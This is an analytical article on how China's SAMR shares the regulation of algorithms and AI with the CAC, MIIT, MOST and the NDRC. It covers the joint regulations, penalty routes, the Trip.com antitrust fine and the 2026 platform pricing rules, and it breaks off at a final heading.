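# How China's market regulator (SAMR) shares the governance of algorithms and AI with the CAC, MIIT and MOST

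## The agencies that govern AI in China and how analysts describe them

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees competition, pricing, consumer protection, advertising and national standards in China. The country has no single regulator for artificial intelligence (AI), and SAMR is one of several agencies with powers over algorithms and AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, takes the lead on binding rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles telecommunications and industrial uses of AI, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles science strategy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, tries to coordinate the other agencies.

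These agencies' responsibilities overlap whenever an algorithm affects a market. Suppose a travel website quotes a higher price to customers who seem willing to pay it. The CAC oversees the site's processing of personal data, and SAMR oversees its pricing. The NDRC also has an interest because it makes price policy.

### SAMR and its powers

SAMR dates from March 2018, when the State Council, China's cabinet, reorganised its ministries. Under the reform plan (printed in Zhengzhou Evening News, 2018), SAMR absorbed three agencies: the administration for industry and commerce, the quality inspection administration (minus its border work, which went to customs) and the food and drug administration. It also took over price supervision and antitrust enforcement from the NDRC, and merger review from the Ministry of Commerce. Until then, the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce had each enforced part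 of the antitrust law.

The national standards authority, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), and the national certification body moved inside SAMR at the same time, but both kept their own names for outside use. Ropes & Gray's *China's New State Market Regulatory Administration* (2018), a law firm's English guide to the merger, abbreviates the certification body as "CAC", which is also the abbreviation for the cyberspace regulator, a separate agency.

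The Chinese government's *国家市场监督管理总局职能配置、内设机构和人员编制规定* (2018), the provisions on SAMR's functions, departments and staffing, sets out what the agency may do. The provisions took effect on 30 July 2018 and give SAMR the rank of a ministry, 27 departments and 805 headquarters posts. SAMR reviews mergers and acts against monopoly agreements, abuse of a dominant market position, and officials who use administrative power to shut out competitors. It also directs investigations of illegal pricing and charging, alongside its work on unfair competition, online trading and advertising.

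SAMR has broader powers over standards than outsiders tend to assume. It approves projects for mandatory national standards, numbers the resulting standards and authorises their release. It formulates recommended national standards and supervises those written by industries, localities and associations. One of its departments manages the national technical committees, including TC260, which drafts cybersecurity and AI safety standards. SAMR is therefore formally above TC260, but in practice the CAC leads the committee.

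The provisions do not mention algorithms or AI, and much of the text covers food safety and product quality. A long clause divides duties between SAMR and six other bodies, including the police, the customs service and the health commission, in enough detail to specify who inspects imported food and who orders recalls of defective goods. It does not cover the CAC, MIIT, MOST or the NDRC. SAMR's founding text therefore did not divide responsibilities between SAMR and the CAC when algorithms became a regulatory problem a few years later.

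The legislature provided a more explicit legal basis in 2022, when the NPC Standing Committee amended the Anti-Monopoly Law through the *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于修改《中华人民共和国反垄断法》的决定* (2022). A new Article 9, in force since 1 August 2022, forbids businesses from using data, algorithms, technology, capital advantages or platform rules for monopolistic conduct that the law prohibits. The article creates no new offence, but it makes clear that the existing ban on cartels covers those run through software. Enforcement stays with SAMR, the State Council's antitrust agency.

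Platforms have remained on SAMR's agenda since. China Daily (2025) reported after SAMR's national work conference in December 2025 that the agency's priorities for 2026 included stronger antitrust enforcement, curbs on "cutthroat competition" and development of the platform economy.

### The other agencies

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the other agencies in 2026, shortly after the American and Chinese governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. His *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* gives each agency a short label and a longer account of its strengths.

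The CAC, "The Regulator", has led the drafting and enforcement of the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. It also runs the systems through which companies register and test models before release. For most of that time, its main concern was the political risk that AI would disrupt existing controls on online content. Sheehan writes that over roughly the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have broadened their focus to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents.

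The NDRC is "The Coordinator", though an informal one. Before ChatGPT, it had little to do with AI policy apart from building computing infrastructure. The leadership then apparently asked it to coordinate the ministries. Nobody announced this, and Sheehan could not confirm how it works, but one account he has heard is that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group across the government. Outward signs of the role are that the NDRC has appeared second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023 and leads the State Council's "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. In 2023, a new National Data Administration under the NDRC also took over some of the CAC's power over data.

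Sheehan calls MIIT's role "Tech Support". MIIT leads on industrial applications, co-issues the CAC's AI regulations, and does much of the technical work behind them. Subordinate bodies do a good part of that work, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests and certifies AI products.

MOST was probably the lead author of China's 2017 national AI plan, and its expert committees wrote the early ethics principles. A 2023 reorganisation made it the office of a new Communist Party commission on science and technology and narrowed its role to strategy, planning and reform of the research system. People in China described it to Sheehan as the country's equivalent of the White House science office. Its part in domestic regulation is now mostly indirect. MOST had pushed for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including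 AI, but MIIT took the lead on the final regulation in 2025. In September 2026, Pan Xiaodong, a former secretary general of MOST, became deputy head of SAMR (Li, 2026, *China's SAMR names science ministry veteran as deputy head*).

Sheehan writes that the turf wars between agencies and individuals are "really hard to understand from the outside", and he asks readers to treat parts of the map as informed speculation.

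His text does not mention SAMR, even in a list of other relevant bodies that includes the police, foreign, commerce and state security ministries. This is probably because he was asking whom the United States should talk to, and a price and competition regulator is an odd partner for a conversation about testing frontier models. SAMR was also absent from the Chinese delegation to the previous AI dialogue in 2024, whose members came from the foreign ministry, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the party's foreign affairs commission. Without SAMR, the map is incomplete as a guide to who can fine a Chinese company over its algorithm.

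### The CAC as a party body

The CAC and SAMR also differ in legal status, as Jamie Horsley explains in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an article for DigiChina, Stanford University's project on Chinese technology policy. The CAC began in 2011 as an office within the propaganda system that managed online content. In 2014 it merged with the office of a party leading group on cybersecurity, which the party upgraded to a commission in March 2018. The State Council's list of its institutions that month described the CAC as one institution with two nameplates and listed it among the bodies directly under the party's Central Committee. The State Council thus formally placed the CAC outside its own system in the same month that SAMR came into being as a State Council agency.

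Horsley argues that this status weakens the CAC's accountability while its powers keep growing. Laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, passed between 2016 and 2021, gave it authority over much of the economy. As of August 2022, it had not published its budget, an annual report on open government information, or the provisions on functions and staffing that administrative agencies normally release. She contrasts it with MIIT, which publishes its budget. SAMR also differs from the CAC in having public provisions on its functions and staffing, which date from 2018.

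The CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after it raised $4.4 billion in New York in mid-2021, and fined it $1.2 billion a year later. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so other companies had to guess at the legal basis.

It is unclear whether anyone can sue the CAC. Horsley found no case against it at the central level. In 2019 a court ruled that the Harbin branch could not be sued because it was not an administrative organ, but in a 2020 case the Shanghai branch seems to have accepted being the defendant. Lee (2022), in *Cyberspace Governance in China*, a report for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), says more categorically that the CAC is not subject to the accountability mechanisms of administrative law. Horsley's more cautious view fits the mixed court record better.

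Her account of the CAC's status still holds. Sheehan in 2026 describes it as the office of the same party commission, although Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi, has replaced him as the commission's chair. The list of unpublished documents is four years old, and the CAC may have published some of them since.

SAMR has the ordinary legal form of a government agency, which normally brings duties to disclose information and exposure to appeals, but it is not independent of the party. Its 2018 provisions require it to uphold the party's "centralised and unified leadership" over market regulation, and the 2022 amendment wrote party leadership into the Anti-Monopoly Law.

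### Who shapes the rules

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) argues that Xi has not made every important decision on AI regulation, contrary to what many foreign observers assume about Chinese policy. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events, the ideology of Xi and the party, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue, and the bureaucracies that write the regulations. He finds that most of the activity on AI has been in the last two layers.

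Part of Sheehan's evidence is that state media had not described Xi as directing the AI rules, though they often do so in other fields, and that the rules lacked the hard-line character of policies Xi ran personally, such as zero-COVID. Sheehan suggests that the CAC is at the centre of the process, and calls it a hub. The CAC takes a topic to the party's Central Committee and, once the committee approves, drafts the rule with help from experts attached to MIIT and MOST. It then brings in other agencies as co-issuers, which secures their support and adds to the means of enforcement.

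Sheehan (2024) describes the drafting in more detail in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. A bureau inside the CAC writes the first version and may consult more than a hundred outside experts. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public for comment, and back to the ministries before publication.

Sheehan's best example concerns food delivery. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of how delivery apps' algorithms drove couriers to run red lights and ride against traffic. The article, which built on years of work by Chinese labour sociologists, went viral. In July 2021 seven agencies, led by SAMR and the CAC, issued guidance in which they told platforms to set delivery times by a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". A month later the CAC included protections for delivery workers in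 its draft regulation on recommendation algorithms, which became the Algorithm Provisions of 2022. People who had advised on the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry prompted these protections.

That is strong evidence for one clause but weaker evidence for a general account, because the same paper also describes considerable pressure from above. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, attacked the news app Toutiao over its algorithms in 2017, and in December 2020 the Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as matters for legislation. Sheehan interprets the listing as a success for the CAC's lobbying, which is plausible but hard to check. His thesis seems to explain the content of the rules better than the choice of what to regulate.

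It may also fit SAMR less well than it fits the CAC. The final Algorithm Provisions include a clause against monopolistic and unfair uses of algorithms that was not in the draft, and Sheehan thinks SAMR most likely asked for the clause when it joined as a co-issuer. He connects the clause with SAMR's 2020–2022 antitrust campaign against the big platforms, which followed Xi's own pledge of "common prosperity".

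In the 2023 paper, Sheehan expected that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, and that MOST's profile might rise. His 2026 map shows the CAC still leading, now working on risks well outside content, and MOST less involved in domestic rule-making than before. His forecast that MIIT would gain ground was more accurate.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang puts more weight on what the agencies want. Her main case in the 2024 paper *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* is the regulation on generative AI. The CAC published a demanding draft on its own in April 2023. Seven agencies issued the final version that July, with much lighter duties for companies. Zhang infers that the agencies negotiated intensely in between, and that MOST, MIIT and the NDRC, which all promote the AI industry, acted as counterweights to the CAC. She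 sees a wider problem of incentives behind this: the Chinese state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little commitment to regulating them strictly.

The ministries negotiated in private, and Zhang infers what happened largely from the differences between two texts. The 2023 slump, which she also discusses, could have softened the rules even if the ministries had never argued. SAMR was not among the seven signatories and does not fit neatly into her scheme. It neither censors content nor runs AI industrial policy, although the Chinese government provisions setting out its duties do charge it with serving new technologies and business models.

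Lee's account is the least tidy, but it may be the most realistic about who does what. He compares the institutions that govern Chinese cyberspace to a "noodle bowl" because they overlap, their authority has no clear limits, and the arrangement owes as much to inertia, infighting and compromise as to design. He profiles nine bodies but not SAMR, which appears in the entries for other bodies as one of the agencies represented in TC260 and as a partner of the police ministry, the CAC and MIIT in a 2019 working group on mobile apps that abuse personal data.

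Lee sees one check on the infighting, the party's cyberspace commission. The commission has the authority to settle disputes between agencies, and it brings them to the attention of the top leadership, which makes agencies less inclined to start them. For SAMR this has a drawback as well as a benefit, since the office that serves the commission is the CAC.

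## Joint AI regulations: when SAMR signs and what its signature does

SAMR co-signed the first of the CAC's AI regulations, the Algorithm Provisions, which came into force in March 2022. It did not sign the CAC's later rules on deepfakes, generative AI and labelling. The next AI regulation it co-signed was the Human-like AI Measures, in April 2026.

### From the CAC's draft to a joint regulation

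The CAC alone released a draft of the Algorithm Provisions on 27 August 2021 and allowed a month for comments. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) translates that draft, which put only the CAC in charge. The final text, dated 31 December 2021, added MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) and SAMR.

Graham Webster compared the two versions in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation of the final text. He lists Article 15 among the additions. It forbids companies from using algorithms to unreasonably restrict other online services, disrupt them, or engage in monopolistic or improper competition. Webster describes the article as "likely reflecting part of SAMR's role", and Sheehan later came to the same view.

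They are probably right, but the CAC could have taken the idea for Article 15 from either of two other developments that autumn. In September, nine agencies, including SAMR, issued general guidance on algorithms, which DigiChina translated as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). In October, the legislature began work on the amendment that put algorithms into the Anti-Monopoly Law.

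The ban on unreasonable price differences, now Article 21, is the clause closest to SAMR's everyday work, but it was already in the CAC's August draft as Article 18. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Paul Triolo explained that platforms were charging more to repeat customers and to people with expensive phones. SAMR may have commented privately before August, but the clause did not depend on its signature.

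According to the preamble in the official Chinese text of the provisions, a CAC office meeting adopted the regulation on 16 November 2021, and MIIT, the MPS and SAMR then formally signed on by "agreeing" to it. Under Article 34, these three agencies also share responsibility with the CAC for interpreting the rules.

### Who does what under the provisions

Under Article 3, the CAC is responsible for "overall coordination" of algorithm governance. The telecommunications, police and market regulators supervise algorithms according to "their respective duties and responsibilities". The same division applies in the provinces. The phrase "respective duties" gives SAMR no new power. It refers to the powers SAMR already has under its own laws and its 2018 provisions.

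Article 23, one of two articles that require the agencies to work together, requires the CAC to set up a system for grading algorithms with the other three. The criteria include an algorithm's capacity to sway public opinion or mobilise people, the number of users, the importance of the data and how much the algorithm interferes in users' behaviour. Market share and effects on prices are not on the list, so SAMR takes part in a grading system built mainly around the CAC's concerns.

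Article 28 is more useful to SAMR. It has the four agencies carry out security assessments together and requires companies to give them the technical and data support they need. A price inspector who wants to know how a booking site calculates its quotes can therefore cite a duty to cooperate that explicitly covers market regulators.

The CAC runs the filing system alone. Under Article 24, any service with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation must file within ten working days of launch, giving the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. Under Article 25, the national or provincial cyberspace office has 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number. The CAC's offices can cancel a filing if the company lied. An algorithm that only sets prices, with no influence on public opinion, seems to fall outside the duty to file, so the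 register is a poor guide to the algorithms that matter most to SAMR.

A ministry does not always sign a regulation that has a clause on its subject area. Article 20 requires platforms to protect the pay and rest of the workers they dispatch, but the labour ministry did not co-issue the regulation.

### Two routes to a penalty

Article 31 of the provisions sets its own fines for some breaches, including addictive algorithms, fake accounts and likes, missing explanations to users and failure to file. If a law or State Council regulation already punishes the conduct, the agencies apply that instead. Otherwise, they can issue a warning and order the company to correct the problem. A company that refuses, or whose breach is serious, faces a suspension of information updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

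If a video app launches a recommendation feed that can influence public opinion without filing its algorithm, the local cyberspace office warns the company and sets a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, the office can fine it up to 100,000 yuan and stop it from updating its content, which would hurt a large platform far more than the fine.

The fines are low because Chinese law limits what ministries can impose through their own rules. Rogier Creemers, a China specialist at Leiden University, noted in DigiChina's expert discussion that the limit had been 30,000 yuan since 1996, and he expected it to rise. In November 2021 the State Council raised the general limit to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for breaches that harm life and health. The final provisions set their maximum fine at the new general limit.

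Article 32, which covers breaches of Articles 15, 21 and several others, sets no fine itself. The agencies must handle these cases under "relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules". For monopolistic conduct, that means the Anti-Monopoly Law, under which SAMR can fine a company 1% to 10% of its previous year's sales for abusing a dominant position.

A dominant shopping platform could breach Article 15 if its search algorithm pushes down merchants who also sell on a rival site, but SAMR would have to build its case under the Anti-Monopoly Law. It would have to define the market, show that the platform dominates it, and show that the conduct restricts competition without good reason. In April 2021, before the provisions existed, SAMR fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan under that law for forcing merchants to sell exclusively on its platforms, and found that Alibaba had used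 data and algorithms to enforce the demand. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China and about 180,000 times the maximum under Article 31.

SAMR's power therefore comes from its own statutes. Article 31 also lets market regulators impose the small fines, so SAMR could in principle fine a company for an addictive video feed, but it has little reason to.

Under Article 32, more than one agency can handle price discrimination covered by Article 21. As Creemers noted, the Personal Information Protection Law also bans unreasonable differences in treatment through algorithmic pricing, and the CAC is the main enforcer of that law. SAMR can examine the same prices under pricing and competition laws. The provisions do not specify which agency should act first.

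### The algorithm campaign of 2024–25

China's regulators often enforce rules through campaigns, in which they pick a few problems and press companies to fix them by a deadline. The CAC ran an algorithm campaign in 2022, soon after the provisions took effect. Its order, the *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022, translated by DigiChina), is addressed to the party's cyberspace offices in the provinces.

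The CAC, MIIT, the MPS and SAMR jointly signed the notice for the next campaign on 12 November 2024, according to a compliance guide by Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao, and the campaign ran until 14 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* dates the public announcement to 24 November.

TechNode listed the agencies' five targets: feeds that trap users in "information cocoons", manipulation of trending topics, algorithms that harm delivery workers, higher prices for loyal customers, and poor service for groups such as children and the elderly. The price demand was more specific than Article 21, barring platforms from varying the price of the same product by a customer's age, occupation or spending level. Delivery platforms had to disclose how they estimated times, calculated costs and planned routes. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities tackle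 algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024) added that the authorities had urged platforms to inspect their algorithms and correct any that might exploit couriers.

Companies had to do much of the work themselves, by checking their own practices against a list attached to the notice. The public could send reports to a CAC email address, so complaints about prices also went to the CAC first.

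The campaign's results are hard to judge because the agencies do not appear to have published a count of violations or fines. MLex's *Chinese local authorities, major platforms respond to algorithm governance campaign* (2025) described local authorities and large platforms as actively taking part about halfway through, which is evidence of activity rather than effect. In January 2026 the CAC led a new trial list of forbidden algorithm practices, which suggests that the campaign had not solved the problem.

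### Who signed the later rules

SAMR did not sign most of the AI rules that followed the Algorithm Provisions. The table takes the signatories of the deep synthesis provisions, which cover deepfakes and similar technology, and the generative AI measures from the signature blocks in the official texts. It takes the issuers of the ethics rules from SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The issuers of the Human-like AI Measures come from the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation (2026).

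| Rule | Date of issue | Lead agency | Co-issuers | SAMR signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis | November 2022 | CAC | MIIT, MPS | No |
| Generative AI | July 2023 | CAC | NDRC, education ministry, MOST, MIIT, MPS, broadcasting regulator | No |
| AI content labelling | March 2025 | CAC | MIIT, MPS, broadcasting regulator | No |
| AI ethics review | March 2026 | MIIT | NDRC, education ministry, MOST, agriculture ministry, health commission, central bank, CAC, Chinese Academy of Sciences, China Association for Science and Technology | No |
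| Human-like AI Measures | April 2026 | CAC | NDRC, MIIT, MPS, SAMR | Yes |

Subject matter partly explains which regulations SAMR signs. The deepfake and labelling rules are mainly about what people see online, and the broadcasting regulator has a more obvious interest in that than SAMR. Subject matter is a weaker explanation for SAMR's absence from the generative AI measures, because Article 4 of those measures bans companies from using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms for monopolistic or unfair competition. The CAC can evidently put a competition clause into a regulation without SAMR as a co-issuer, which weakens the inference that Article 15 of the Algorithm Provisions must have come from SAMR.

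A signature is good evidence that an agency agreed to a regulation and accepted some part in carrying it out. It is much weaker evidence of influence, because the agency may have pushed for a clause or may only have been asked to sign. A missing signature is even weaker evidence that the agency has no role. For example, SAMR enforces the Anti-Monopoly Law against AI companies that fix prices with their competitors, whether or not it signed the rules that cover their chatbots.

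### How MIIT took over ethics review

The ethics rules are the only entry in the table that the CAC does not lead, and they began with a different ministry, MOST. In September 2021 a national committee of AI governance experts issued ethical norms, which MOST published on its website. The norms had 18 specific requirements for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. In 2023 MOST led ten bodies in issuing trial measures on ethics review for science and technology in general. MIIT was third on the list of issuing bodies.

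MIIT then took the lead on AI. Mayer Brown's *Artificial intelligence a brave new world* (2025) reported that MIIT and other agencies published draft measures on 22 August 2025. MIIT issued the final version on 20 March 2026, with MOST fourth among the ten issuers. In May, Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that MIIT was starting trials in provinces with national AI pilot zones.

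Under Article 29 of the 2026 measures, MOST still guides the oversight of science ethics across the country, while MIIT and other departments govern the ethics of AI. MIIT's explanation of the measures (2026) describes the 2023 rules as the general foundation and the new ones as an adaptation to AI. MOST and MIIT decide with other departments which AI projects need a second review by outside experts. This division of work fits MOST's move towards strategy after the 2023 reorganisation.

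An organisation whose AI research could raise ethical risks sets up a review committee or hires an outside centre. The committee normally decides within 30 days and checks approved projects at least once a year. Outside experts then review the riskiest projects, such as systems that strongly affect people's emotions or algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. Under Article 26, a project can be exempted from this expert review if it already goes through algorithm filing or similar controls that cover ethics. MIIT presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. It also means that the CAC's process takes precedence over MIIT's where the two overlap.

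SAMR did not sign the measures, even though they promote ethics standards and encourage certification of companies' ethics management, and both the standards authority and the certification body sit within SAMR. The reason may be that the measures have no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers instead to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and SAMR is not the main enforcer of any of them.

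### What the Human-like AI Measures ask of SAMR

The Human-like AI Measures followed the same process as the Algorithm Provisions. The CAC published a draft in its own name on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. Four other agencies joined it in issuing the final text on 10 April, and the measures came into force on 15 July.

The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. They do not cover customer service bots or work assistants. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

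SAMR has few specific tasks. Article 4 puts the CAC in charge of coordination and makes other agencies, including market regulators, responsible within their own duties. These agencies also include the press and publication authority, which did not sign, so an agency can have duties under a joint regulation without signing it.

The CAC does most of the routine supervision. Companies send safety assessments to its provincial offices before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Those offices review the reports and share information from them with other departments. SAMR can expect to receive some of this information, but the measures do not specify what or when.

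SAMR's position on enforcement is weaker than under the Algorithm Provisions. Articles 29 and 30, which set out who can summon a company's managers and who can punish the company, name the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and the police, followed by "and other departments", which could include SAMR. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also names only those four agencies when it explains the penalties to companies. The fines reach 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the breach harms someone's life or health.

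Consumer protection is the most likely reason SAMR signed. Article 8 bans using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, and Article 14 requires a way for parents to limit children's spending. A companion app that pressures a lonely user to buy virtual gifts would be a natural case for SAMR, probably under consumer law. However, consumer protection was not prominent in the official case for the rules. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a CAC official spoke of harm to minors, information security, health and safety, and ethics.

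### A platform plan led by MIIT

In June 2026 MIIT took the lead on a plan that covers algorithms and is clearly within SAMR's field. It runs from 2026 to 2028 and aims to help large internet platforms and smaller companies work together better. The announcement on MIIT's website lists the issuers as MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC, MOST, the Ministry of Commerce, SAMR and the National Data Administration. Xinhua's *China unveils action plan on coordinated development of platform enterprises* (2026) includes deeper governance of algorithms and online traffic and more transparent algorithms among the plan's tasks.

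MIIT's lead showed in the press coverage as well as in the order of names. Wang (2026) reported in *工信部等7部门联合印发行动方案*, for the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, that an official from MIIT's communications bureau had explained the plan to the press. The article's other expert source was the head of CAICT, the think tank under MIIT.

Yet many of the plan's tasks are SAMR's ordinary work. The financial news outlet Yicai lists reasonable platform fees, protection of merchants' rights, curbs on destructive price competition, action against counterfeits, and product inspections and recalls. MIIT probably led because the plan is mainly about industrial development. An action plan cannot create fines under Chinese law, so the agencies will need a statute to punish a platform that keeps overcharging its merchants, and SAMR enforces the most relevant statutes.

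## Algorithmic pricing: the Trip.com decision and the 2026 pricing rules

On 25 July 2026, SAMR ordered Trip.com, China's largest online travel company, to pay 5.179 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position in hotel booking. SAMR brought the case alone, under the Anti-Monopoly Law. Two newer instruments cover some of the same conduct: the Platform Pricing Rules, which the NDRC, SAMR and the CAC issued together, and the algorithm negative list, a CAC-led trial list of practices forbidden to consumer service platforms.

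### How Trip.com controlled hotel prices

Trip.com classed hotels as special-tier, gold-tier or unlabelled. Its app showed special-tier hotels to the most customers, and in return they could not sell rooms through rival platforms. The other hotels could use rivals but had to give Trip.com the lowest price on the internet. According to Xinhua's *让平台经济规范向好* (2026), a gold-tier hotel had to charge at least 20 yuan or 5% less on Trip.com than elsewhere. An unlabelled hotel could not charge more on Trip.com than on other platforms.

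Trip.com did not always write its demand for exclusivity into contracts. New Yellow River's *携程为何挨了最重的罚，原因曝光* (2026), a press account of the case, reports that the company's business managers passed it on orally. Software then checked whether hotels complied. A tool called the "price-adjustment assistant" scanned rival sites and cut a hotel's price on Trip.com if it found a lower one there.

Hotels also described a second tool, which enforced a required 5% discount. If a room cost 100 yuan on Meituan, a rival platform, it had to cost 95 yuan on Trip.com. If the hotel charged 98 yuan instead, Trip.com took the 3 yuan difference out of the hotel's income. A hotel in Jiangsu complained that Trip.com had switched on the price-adjustment assistant nine times without permission, and that a holiday rate had fallen from 480 yuan to 130. These accounts come from hotels and their trade association,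 which were in dispute with the company, but SAMR also found that Trip.com had lowered prices without hotels' consent.

If a hotel broke the terms, Trip.com could take away its label, lower its search ranking, remove it from the platform or take money from its deposit. Some hotels said that losing the gold label reduced their traffic for 15 days to a month. For a hotel that gets most of its guests through the app, the lost traffic can cost more than a fine.

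Trip.com argued that its lowest-price demand benefited travellers. It also said that hotels would otherwise free-ride on its marketing by letting guests find them on Trip.com and then offering a lower price elsewhere. SAMR rejected both arguments and held that short-term prices are not the only measure of consumers' interests, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *A costly trip*.

Trip.com's terms do harm mainly by making it harder for rival platforms to compete on commission. Suppose a new platform charges hotels a commission of 8% and Trip.com charges 15%. Hotels could normally pass on part of the saving as a lower room price, and guests would switch to the new platform. Under Trip.com's terms, a hotel that did this had to cut its price on Trip.com as well, so the new platform gained little from its low commission. The free-riding argument still has some merit. In 2024 the European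 Court of Justice refused to exempt such clauses from competition law automatically, but it left room to assess their effects case by case.

### The investigation and the fine

SAMR's investigation of Trip.com followed a large number of complaints from hotels and others in 2025. The market regulators of Guizhou province and the city of Zhengzhou each summoned the company that year, and SAMR opened its own case in January 2026. Its investigators made on-site inspections, took evidence from hotels and competing platforms, and analysed more than 10,000 gigabytes of data. They also examined technical documents and the algorithms' code, and consulted outside experts.

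SAMR could therefore study a pricing algorithm using its ordinary investigative powers, without relying on the CAC's filing system. SAMR's announcement, which the financial outlet Yicai reprinted as *滥用市场支配地位实施垄断行为 携程被罚没51.79亿元* (2026), mentions no other agency.

SAMR found that Trip.com was dominant in China's online hotel booking market, with more than half of both transaction value and revenue from 2020 to 2025. It classed the exclusivity demand as restricting whom hotels could deal with, and the lowest-price demand as imposing unreasonable trading conditions.

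The fine was 7.5% of Trip.com's 2025 sales in China, which were 46.958 billion yuan:

46.958 billion × 0.075 = 3.52185 billion yuan

SAMR put the fine at 3.521 billion yuan, which Slaughter and May round up to 3.522 billion. SAMR also confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains, bringing the total to 5.179 billion. Separately, Trip.com had to return 122 million yuan in deposits to the hotels. The fine was a higher percentage of sales than in the 2021 cases against Alibaba (4%) and Meituan (3%).

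SAMR confiscated the commission Trip.com had earned on bookings for which it had lowered the hotel's price. Slaughter and May question this method because some guests would have booked at the original price anyway. On that view, only the extra commission was an illegal gain. SAMR confiscated nothing for the exclusivity demand because it could not tell which bookings had resulted from the demand.

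Trip.com accepted the decision and announced 19 corrective measures, including the removal of its price-adjustment tools.

### Who does what under the Platform Pricing Rules

The NDRC, SAMR and the CAC issued the Platform Pricing Rules on 9 December 2025, and the rules took effect on 10 April 2026 for five years. Huanqiu's *三部门联合出台新规* reports that the three agencies jointly consulted the public on the draft in August and September 2025, whereas the CAC had released the draft of the Algorithm Provisions alone.

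The law firm guide *China's new internet platform pricing rules* (Allen & Gledhill, 2026) sets out the main duties. A platform may not force merchants to cut prices, to charge no more on its site than on other sales channels, or to switch on automatic price matching. It also may not get the same result indirectly by reducing a merchant's traffic, lowering its search ranking or deducting its deposit. The rules make an exception for platforms whose business model requires them to set uniform prices themselves.

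Much of this resembles the conduct in the Trip.com case, but the rules apply to platforms of any size, so an agency does not have to prove dominance.

The rules also cover algorithmic price discrimination, which means using data about customers to charge them different prices for the same thing on the same terms. Suppose a website offers two people the same room for the same night, with the same right to cancel, but quotes one of them 500 yuan and the other 560 because the second customer's past bookings suggest that she rarely compares prices. The site breaks the rules if it isn't adequately open with her about this. Platforms that charge customers different prices must display their pricing rules prominently. They may raise prices when demand is high, but they must explain the factors involved and show any surcharge separately from a fixed base price.

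Allen & Gledhill describes the ban as applying to price differences "without adequate transparency to the consumer", so a platform might argue that it can charge a loyal customer more if it publishes its method. That defence would be weak if the notice were too vague for the customer to understand her own price, and other laws could still forbid the practice.

Another clause bans businesses from using algorithms, data or platform rules to collude and manipulate prices. Two competing ticket sites could break it by agreeing to use software that keeps their service fees the same. Competitors can also reach similar prices simply by watching each other, so regulators need evidence of coordination as well as matching prices.

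Platforms must keep their pricing and transaction data, appoint internal price supervisors and cooperate with SAMR. The records matter because an algorithm may show a price to one customer for only a few seconds, and without them an inspector would have little more than the customer's screenshot.

The three agencies keep their usual roles under the rules. The NDRC makes price policy, SAMR punishes most illegal pricing, and the CAC oversees personal data. The CAC can also demand algorithm filings and security assessments where its own rules require them. All three can issue warnings and summon companies.

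Caixin's *Regulators Summon Trip.com, Meituan Over Train Ticket Sales Practices* (2026) reports that in June, SAMR, the CAC and the railway regulator jointly summoned seven travel platforms over deceptive ticket sales and data privacy violations.

The two agencies have also issued separate rules on how platforms write and apply their own terms. These rules repeat the ban on algorithmic price discrimination, as Xin reports in *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*.

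Under the E-commerce Law, a platform that seriously restricts its merchants faces a fine of at most 2 million yuan, and there is no penalty for a minor breach that it corrects promptly and that caused no harm. Trip.com's fine under the Anti-Monopoly Law was about 1,760 times that maximum. Slaughter and May give two other reasons why SAMR chose the Anti-Monopoly Law: Trip.com's dominance was fairly uncontroversial, and much of the conduct took place before the Platform Pricing Rules existed.

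### Pledges under the algorithm negative list

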